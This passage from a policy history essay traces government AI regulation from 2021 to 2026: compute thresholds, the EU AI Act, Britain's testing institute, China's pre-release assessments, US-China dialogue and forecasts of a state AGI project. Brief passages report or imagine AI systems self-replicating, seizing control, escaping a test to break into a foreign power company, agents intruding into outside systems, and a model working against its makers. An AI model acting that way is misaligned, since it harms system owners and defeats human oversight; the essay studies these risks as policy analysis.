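Both the order and the European Union's AI Act set thresholds based on the compute used to train a model, with the Act's set at 10²⁵ operations. Critics argue that compute is the wrong measure because it is at best a rough guide to what a model can do, and a model's abilities are only a rough guide to the harm it will cause. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base rules on.

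Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. They argue that a regulator needs some way to choose which models to examine, that compute is easy to calculate and known before a model exists, and that a compute threshold spares small companies that cannot afford large training runs. They would use the threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it would lead to notification and tests, and the test results would determine what the company had to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and opposes using compute alone for high-stakes decisions.

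This argument is a good defence of Biden's order, which only required reporting, but it would be a poor defence of a rule that banned or licensed every model above the threshold. The difference mattered when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to Moody's, he did so partly because the bill concentrated on large models and did not cover the risks of smaller ones. Heim and Koessler concede that some small models are dangerous and want other laws to deal with them. The order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data was one attempt to include them.

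A fixed number also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the compute behind the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose last model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American threshold, will pass it in about 14 months. This growth might be a reason to raise the threshold, so that officials do not receive too many reports on ordinary models. But better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler think it is not obvious which way the threshold should move. The order sensibly required the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly.

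The objection to training-compute thresholds that has gained most ground since 2023 is that models can improve after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning, can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommended counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points to a larger gap. Models can now reach better answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, which takes computation during use rather than training. In Ansari's example, which is illustrative rather than measured, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴, putting the model far below either threshold. Ansari still considers training thresholds necessary, though not sufficient. They remain a reasonable way to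 find the richest developers but are much less reliable for finding every dangerous model.

Enforcement was another weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that regulators rely on the companies' own figures and have no independent way to check them. Heim and Koessler reply that data centre owners could confirm how much computing a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. The American order had the beginnings of such a check, because officials could have compared a company's declared training runs with the clusters on the government's list. The order did not last long enough to show how well this would work.

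### Revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Biden's order through one titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Because Biden had created the reporting duty without Congress, Trump could end it the same way. His administration adopted no equivalent duty that year, and the arrangement it made in June 2026 was voluntary.

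In Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), the community gave an 89% chance that a president would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028, for a Brier score of about 0.01. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) asked whether the reporting duty itself would be in place at the end of 2025. Its forecast, which included bots, was still 15% on 1 November 2025, more than nine months after Trump had revoked the order.

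Metaculus had to annul a third question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), about whether officials would find before 2026 that a model had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Forecasters had put the chance at 90%, but once the order was no longer in force, no federal agency had a duty to count such models.

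## Britain, the European Union, China and talks between states

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's requirement that American developers report their largest training runs to the US government. From August of that year, they had to report those runs to the European Commission if they wanted to sell the resulting models in Europe. Britain by then ran a state laboratory that tested models before release, though it had no legal power to make developers provide them. China did not allow chatbots to be released to the public until officials had reviewed the provider's test results. Much of the difference between these governments' rules comes from the different worries they started with in 2021.

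### Britain

Britain acknowledged the danger of uncontrollable AI in an official document unusually early. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan published that September to make the country an "AI superpower", said that ministers took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Non-aligned AI pursues goals that people did not intend. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate work on assessing such risks, and central government would work with the security services to consider both narrow and general AI as "a top-level security issue".

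Gooen's complaint three months later that governments were ignoring AGI was only slightly wrong about Britain. The passage takes up a few lines in a document mostly about skills, data and investment, and it came with no budget. The main legal power it mentioned came from the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers. Since January 2022, buyers have had to notify the government before acquiring certain companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can use the Act to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British laboratory, but not to control what the laboratory trains.

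In April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large models. It soon hired Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just published an essay about the race towards "God-like" AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He wanted the state to be able to examine the models first.

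#### The Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or unintentional. They promised to study the risks together, but the declaration did not limit their own development or use of AI.

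On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to do this testing for Britain.

The Bletchley declaration is weak as policy but good evidence of awareness. The American and Chinese governments both signed it without a disaster to prompt them, and it addressed a danger that Schmidt and Work had left out of their 2021 letter.

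#### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the closing declaration of the Paris summit. The institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. It would also share a new team with the Home Office.

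The institute's work changed little under its new name. Its researchers had tested for cyber and biological dangers from the beginning, and they kept studying whether models could escape human control. But the new American administration preferred the word "security" to "safety", and the institute needed American goodwill because almost all of the models it tests come from American companies.

Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers for early access to their models. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that in August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He added that ministers might legislate if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

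The institute's access to frontier models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. In October Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not have obliged an American company to defy its own government and send an unreleased model abroad.

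#### A bill that has not come

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which sets out ministers' plans for Parliament. It first planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. In June 2025 the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that the government had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, for fear of driving away investment (*Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*).

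Kyle then proposed a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, over which ministers were already in dispute with musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney. Adding a second dispute was unlikely to help the bill pass sooner. By spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), there was still neither a bill nor a consultation. Public opinion was not the obstacle, since 88% of Britons in a survey cited by Mediafax thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

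The British government still did not introduce an AI bill after a change of prime minister and a summer of AI incidents. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would prohibit developing and operating artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace, circumvent or neutralise the human authorities. Under the bill, the government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could contribute to such a system.

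The definition treats loss of control as a national-security threat, as the 2021 strategy had in softer words. It is hard to apply because a regulator would have to know what a system could do to the state before anyone had built it, so in practice the regulator would have to rely on the list of precursors. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to go much further without government support. Ministers had also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down a model in an emergency.

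The government responded with plans that Narayan announced on 12 October. Officials would use frontier models to find weaknesses in government computers before attackers did. Pilot schemes had already found and fixed more than 1,000 weaknesses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Ministers would also amend a cyber security bill already in the House of Lords to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

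Narayan called dependence on foreign technology "a question of national security". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added that even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies. Her description is accurate. Five years after the strategy, Britain had one of the world's most expert public bodies on dangerous models, but no law required the developers of those models to work with it.

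### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month after the American commission's final report, but the two documents have little in common. The Act began as a product-safety law. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. It contained no rules for general-purpose models and excluded military AI.

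#### How the security exclusion works

The EU's AI Act excludes national security mainly because the EU's founding treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The Union therefore has little authority over how an army or intelligence service uses software. The first draft of the Act exempted only military systems, but the member states widened the exemption during negotiations. The final Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work.

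The word "exclusively" decides the mixed cases:

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A contractor builds a targeting system for an army alone | No |
| An army uses a translation program that is on general sale | Not to the army's use, but the company's civilian sales remain covered |
| Police borrow a surveillance system built for the army | Yes, for the police use |
| A company sells one drone-vision system to armies and farmers | Yes, though the army's own use stays exempt |

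The Act's exclusion refers to AI *systems*, meaning finished applications. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose *models*, which applications are built on. A developer that puts such a model on the European market must meet those duties even if a defence ministry is one of its customers.

In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, Cheverton (2025) argues that armies should stop treating civil AI rules as irrelevant to them. Her paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes several ways these rules affect armies despite a military exemption. Armies increasingly buy tools built on commercial models, so rules that change those models change what armies can buy. Limits on police surveillance shrink the market for technology that intelligence services also want, which raises its price. Privacy and copyright law can restrict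 the data available for training. A public register of AI models might help an enemy if it revealed which model a military tool was built on. Courts could add to the uncertainty by applying civil liability law to a defence ministry outside combat.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Cheverton mostly describes what could happen and does not measure the harm to any army so far. Primer AI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored the paper. Cheverton also recognises that the influence can be helpful. Armies that adopt civilian technical standards and testing tools may save money, and military and civilian drones that share airspace need compatible safety rules anyway.

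#### The threshold of 10²⁵

Lawmakers added general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act during the negotiations, and the hardest bargaining came in late 2023. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral in Paris. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties, light for all general-purpose models and heavier for those with "systemic risk".

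The Act presumes that a model belongs in the heavier layer if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. By outside estimates GPT-4 had already passed this level, so the European rule applied to existing technology while the American one waited for the next generation. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
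2. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides.
3. If the presumption stands, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from thieves and report serious incidents.

The Commission can also place a model in this layer for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users, so the compute figure is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

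The EU AI Act's explanatory text lists loss of human control, offensive cyber abilities, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the systemic risks. Biden's order has a similar list. The EU has no authority over its members' national security, but it adopted a binding law against some of the gravest security risks of AI by treating them as defects in a product.

The Act's duties on these models began in August 2025, and its timetable allowed the Commission to fine developers from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice explaining how to comply, but Meta refused.

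#### Delay, computing power and sovereignty

Other parts of the Act ran late. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, McGuire, Duffy and colleagues expected the high-risk duties to take full effect in August 2026. The Act's largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But in November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and businesses had complained about the burden. The new duties that IBTimes UK reported on 2 August 2026 were about transparency.

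The postponed rules protect job applicants and borrowers, and the Commission's proposal did not change the start date for the duties covering the most powerful models, so the delay was not a retreat on security.

European leaders were also becoming more worried about having too little AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", publicly supported data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and soon planned for up to five. In January 2026 the member states changed the rules of the EU's joint supercomputing body so that it could support the gigafactories. Five of them would hold about 500,000 chips, fewer than the number of older chips the United States cleared for sale to Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026.

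This aim is usually called "sovereignty", meaning the ability to run important AI without another country's permission. Adam Segal, one of McGuire's co-authors, observed that many people outside the two leading countries, especially Europeans, were talking about it. American actions in 2026 gave them reasons to. Washington had kept foreign testers away from new models, and on 20 November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He made the remark at a press conference without giving details, and it was not a policy, but European governments that rent most of their computing power from American companies could hardly ignore it.

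By 2026, the Europeans had therefore come to share the American commission's concern of 2021, that AI was an asset and they had too little of it. Unlike the Americans, they had turned to AI's hazards first and already had a law on them in force.

### China

China's leaders had recognised AI as an asset by July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in it by 2030. China's first binding rules on AI, however, were about information. From March 2022, companies had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

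#### Assessment before release

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, extended this approach to chatbots. Seven agencies issued them, led by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Article 17 requires a provider whose service can shape public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

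A technical standard of February 2024 explains what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and going on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. The provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and run three checks:

- On at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, 90% or more of the answers must be acceptable.
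- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history.

The last check stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. The provider sends the results to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews them and passes the case to Beijing. By March 2025 the national regulator had registered 346 services.

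Registration is formally a filing, but companies wait for it before they open a service to the public, so it works much like a licence. Three months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, China had something rather similar, though its system mainly checked what the models would write. The three tests would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or copy itself to another computer.

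The coverage is also almost the reverse of that in Biden's order. The American duty applied during training, whether or not the company ever released the model. The Chinese measures require a harmless chatbot with millions of users to register, but they exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public in China, even those training a very dangerous model for internal use.

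Since September 2025 China has required providers to put visible labels on AI-made text, images, sound and video that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI explicitly. Kat Duffy, writing with McGuire and colleagues, thinks the amended law emphasises central state oversight. The new article provides for support for research and computing infrastructure, and for better monitoring of risks.

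#### "Under human control"

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control in September 2021, the same month as the British strategy. That month, an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms under which people should be able to suspend an AI system at any moment and AI should always remain under human control. The wording returned in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

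The most explicit text is China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, published by the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, which reports to the internet regulator. It includes the risk that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This description of AI takeover is more direct than anything in the EU's AI Act. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

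Caution is warranted because the framework is guidance, and a company that ignores the passage on takeover breaks no law. The vocabulary is also ambiguous. *Anquan* means both safety and security, and *kekong*, "controllable", is also used in two senses. In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. In the same speech he asked for chips and software that were "independent and controllable", meaning that no foreign government could cut them off. A count of the word in his speeches would therefore mix concern about AI systems with concern about American export controls.

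An advisory committee wrote China's early text on human control of AI in 2021, but by 2026 the head of state, Xi Jinping, was raising the matter with President Trump. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Xi telling Trump in September that the two countries had to make sure AI development was "always under human control". Xi repeated the point in November.

### What each government recognised first

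| Government | Early official concern | First major binding act | Binding duties on powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rivals' use of AI, and its own lead (March 2021) | Chip export controls, October 2022 | Reporting, October 2023 to January 2025 |
| European Union | Harm to consumers and rights (April 2021) | AI Act, in force August 2024 | Since August 2025 |
| Britain | National advantage and, briefly, non-aligned AGI (September 2021) | Screening of takeovers, January 2022 | None |
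| China | National advantage (2017), then public opinion | Registration of algorithms, March 2022 | Only for services open to the public, since August 2023 |

The EU ended up with the most durable rules for dangerous AI models, though it had not mentioned such models by 2021. Governments' official statements at that time would probably have suggested that Britain would be the first to restrain the developers of these models, but it was not.

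Kingdon's idea of a policy window explains these different responses fairly well. When ChatGPT made general-purpose models a public problem, the EU had a large AI bill halfway through its legislature, and negotiators could add a chapter on them. China's internet regulator had an algorithm registry it could extend, and Biden had the Defense Production Act. British ministers had an institute but no bill, and by the time they had learned enough from the institute to draft one, the American administration had changed and they no longer wanted to go first.

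Britain's economic position probably mattered too. Companies can leave its market of under 70 million people more easily than the EU's market of 450 million, and British ministers were courting the same companies for investment.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made the same commitment in 2022, but this was China's first such statement with the United States. The promise was easy in some ways, because neither leader wanted to hand the decision to a machine, neither had to give up a weapon, and nobody could verify compliance. But it covers a well-defined decision that only a few people can take.

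Little more happened for eighteen months, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report in TAG24. Then in May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. By then Anthropic had built Mythos, a model it withheld from general release so that hackers could not exploit it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides would set up a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors. This was a natural place for rivals to begin, because both governments fear criminals and terrorists, and keeping models from them doesn't require either government to restrain itself.

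Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese commerce ministry, that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. This is a slightly odd setting for a discussion of dangerous models. Security officials and diplomats had led the American side in 2024, but two years later trade negotiators handled the subject.

Days afterwards, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official versions, which match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese text, like Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial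 intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House set a November deadline for the next meeting.

The channel would be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States, and Washington would need to persuade them quickly that nobody had ordered it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche raising this kind of case. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal.

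A message through the channel would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack would send the same message. The announcement also left basic questions open. Stephen Wu, an investor who follows the subject, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the channel at each end.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

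Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the scope of this agreement inconsistently in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but applied the ban on autonomy to "major military actions". Later he spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

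The broadest version of the promise would prevent a ship's defences from shooting down a missile without a person's approval, while the narrowest would let a general approve an invasion and leave every strike within it to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each attack, and found no answer from the administration.

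China may not have made the promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention armies. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower but is far better evidence of an agreement, because both governments put it in their own records.

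Trump's position was unclear that week. On the day of the meeting, he was speaking against international rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he told reporters in Washington that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what these would be. Bessent maintained that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The government saw no contradiction in treating AI as both a danger it shared with China and an asset over which the two countries competed.

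The two presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, so the talks have gone further than the meeting of two cabinet officials that Yudkowsky thought possible in 2021. His pessimism about the substance of talks has held up better, since neither country has accepted a limit on training or releasing a model. At the start of 2026, Michael Horowitz judged in the collection by McGuire and colleagues that large binding agreements on AI were unlikely that year, and none had appeared by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

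### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The longest-running talks on military AI concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. The members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision, and for 13 years they produced principles and reports but no draft treaty.

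That changed slightly in the early hours of 21 November 2026, when a five-day review conference ended with a decision to develop an international instrument within two years. A group of government experts will write it and recommend its legal status. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", which suggests a treaty, so the conference settled on "develop".

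The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the experts would work out which weapons the laws of war already prohibit and which ones states could permit under rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The outcome fell well short of the binding treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026.

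The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). It wants to ban those that target people directly or have effects nobody can predict, and to limit the others. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Geneva mandate "watered-down".

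In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. But few generals thought such lasers would win a war, so armies lost little by giving them up, as with chemical weapons. Armies already use weapons with some autonomy and want more, partly because drones that choose their own targets keep working when the enemy jams the radio link.

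A majority of states could move the talks outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s to get a treaty. A treaty made there would bind the states that joined, but the United States and Russia could stay out. Within the convention, both countries have to agree to the result, so they have ample opportunity to weaken it over the next two years.

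## 2024 and 2025: forecasts of a government-run AGI project

The reporting duties, tests and international promises of 2023 left private companies in charge of building their models. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

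### Aschenbrenner's argument

The prediction rests on a chain of events:

1. Models keep improving in large jumps. By 2025 or 2026 they beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving, and by 2027 or 2028 AI agents widely automate software engineering and other office work.
2. With each jump, more scientists, executives and officials come to believe that AGI is close. Physicists came round in a similar way to Leo Szilard's early view that an atomic bomb was possible.
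3. Something frightening happens. A model helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems by itself, or the government discovers that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories.
4. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
5. Between late 2026 and 2028 the project begins. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.

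Aschenbrenner said that his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, but he spent much of the chapter arguing that the state should take charge. He thought that a private company could not protect a finished model from Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command what would amount to the world's most powerful weapon, and that competing companies would not slow down when safety required it. These reasons support the prediction only if officials come to accept them in time, and he expected officials to be late and clumsy.

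He was also vague about what the project would look like. He allowed for literal nationalisation but thought it more likely that the laboratories would work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies. This makes the prediction more plausible but harder to judge, since a large enough defence contract might count. The Manifold market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* was more specific. It used his own sentences as conditions, including that a core team of at least 200 moves to a secure location. In January 2025 it traded at 35%.

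### Covid and the bomb

Aschenbrenner first compared AGI to Covid. In late February 2020 he could see infections growing exponentially while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated funds worth more than 10% of GDP. He expected the response to AGI to be equally late, crude and dramatic.

Soares had used the same pandemic to argue that governments do not learn from warnings. Both can be right, because Soares was looking at rules on dangerous research and Aschenbrenner at the emergency. The analogy is good evidence that Congress can spend enormous sums quickly when it is frightened, but weak evidence that the government would take control of an industry. To get a vaccine in 2020, the government paid private companies and ordered doses in advance, and the companies kept running their own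 development programmes.

The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for control, although it started slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. An advisory committee followed, but Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, about 28 months after the letter.

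The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak mainly because nobody in 1941 was selling atomic energy, so the government had no profitable industry to take over and no shareholders to fight. The economic historian Adam Tooze made a version of this point in a column whose Arabic edition is *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"). He was responding to the Trump White House, which had compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, with the wartime effort. He wrote that the leading figures in AI are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest, whereas those of the 1940s project were scientists, soldiers and officials. The money for AI came at first from technology companies' own reserves and later from Wall Street. Tooze added that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, which the Trump administration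 and Elon Musk strongly oppose. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Its specific proposals were milder than that model suggests. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence orders. These measures would have made the government a very large customer of those companies, but would not necessarily have given officials the power to start or stop a training run.

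Less than four years after Schmidt and Work's letter, official advisers were treating AGI as a national goal. The commission saw it as an asset to win, but Congress has not funded the programme.

### Soft nationalisation

Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI policy, published the main rival forecast in 2024. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that fears about national security would draw the American government into AI development. But they expected the government to gain control gradually, through many separate powers, which they called soft nationalisation.

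They thought an outright takeover was unlikely, partly because policymakers mostly believed that private competition was why the United States led in AI, and taking over the companies would seem to put that lead at risk. A takeover would also be very difficult in practice. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which a complete takeover might also have to include, was worth about $3 trillion. The government could also probably get what it wanted with much less effort.

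Convergence described 13 groups of powers and arranged most of them from the lightest to the most intrusive. Some examples:

| Area | Light | Stronger | Most intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Inspections | Officials stationed permanently in the laboratory |
| Training | Disclosure of large training runs | Government approval beforehand | A ban above some threshold |
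| Customers | A list of major customers | Government approval of large contracts | The state as sole distributor |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on foreign travel | Government employment |
| Computing power | Reports on its use | Caps and permits | State ownership of large clusters |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A "golden share" with a veto | Purchase of the whole company |

They expected the government to choose a package of these powers for each crisis, rather than adopt them in a fixed order, and to add stronger measures as its worries grew. In one scenario, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers in 2027, and Washington responds with travel limits, officials in the laboratories and more joint research. In another, Chinese advances in drone swarms in 2029 lead to security clearances, export controls on research and government seats on company boards.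 Full nationalisation appears only in a scenario set in 2035, in which the government takes over a small biotechnology firm whose AI can design dangerous viruses.

Soft nationalisation is a better description of how American governments usually behave. In the chip controls, for example, officials kept adding to an existing power. But the idea is so broad that almost any policy seems to confirm it. It includes one-off contracts of the kind Palantir has with the government, and a duty to report training runs, which Biden had already imposed. Convergence gave no probabilities or deadlines, and said its stories were illustrations. To test the idea, a forecaster would need to specify which powers, taken together, amount to control.

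### The state in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, gives the government a much larger role than Kokotajlo's 2021 story did. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Some officials want to nationalise OpenBrain, but the president decides against it after the company's executives argue that nationalisation would ruin what makes it successful.

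In the AI 2027 scenario, a memo leaked in October 2027 shows that the newest model from OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, may be working against its makers. The public is furious, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee the project. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the committee slows development. If it does, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

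The scenario combines the other two forecasts. The state gains its powers piece by piece, as Convergence expected, but within a single year it has nearly as much power as Aschenbrenner described. The leaked memo is also a warning shot, and politicians react to it within weeks.

### The 2025 workshop

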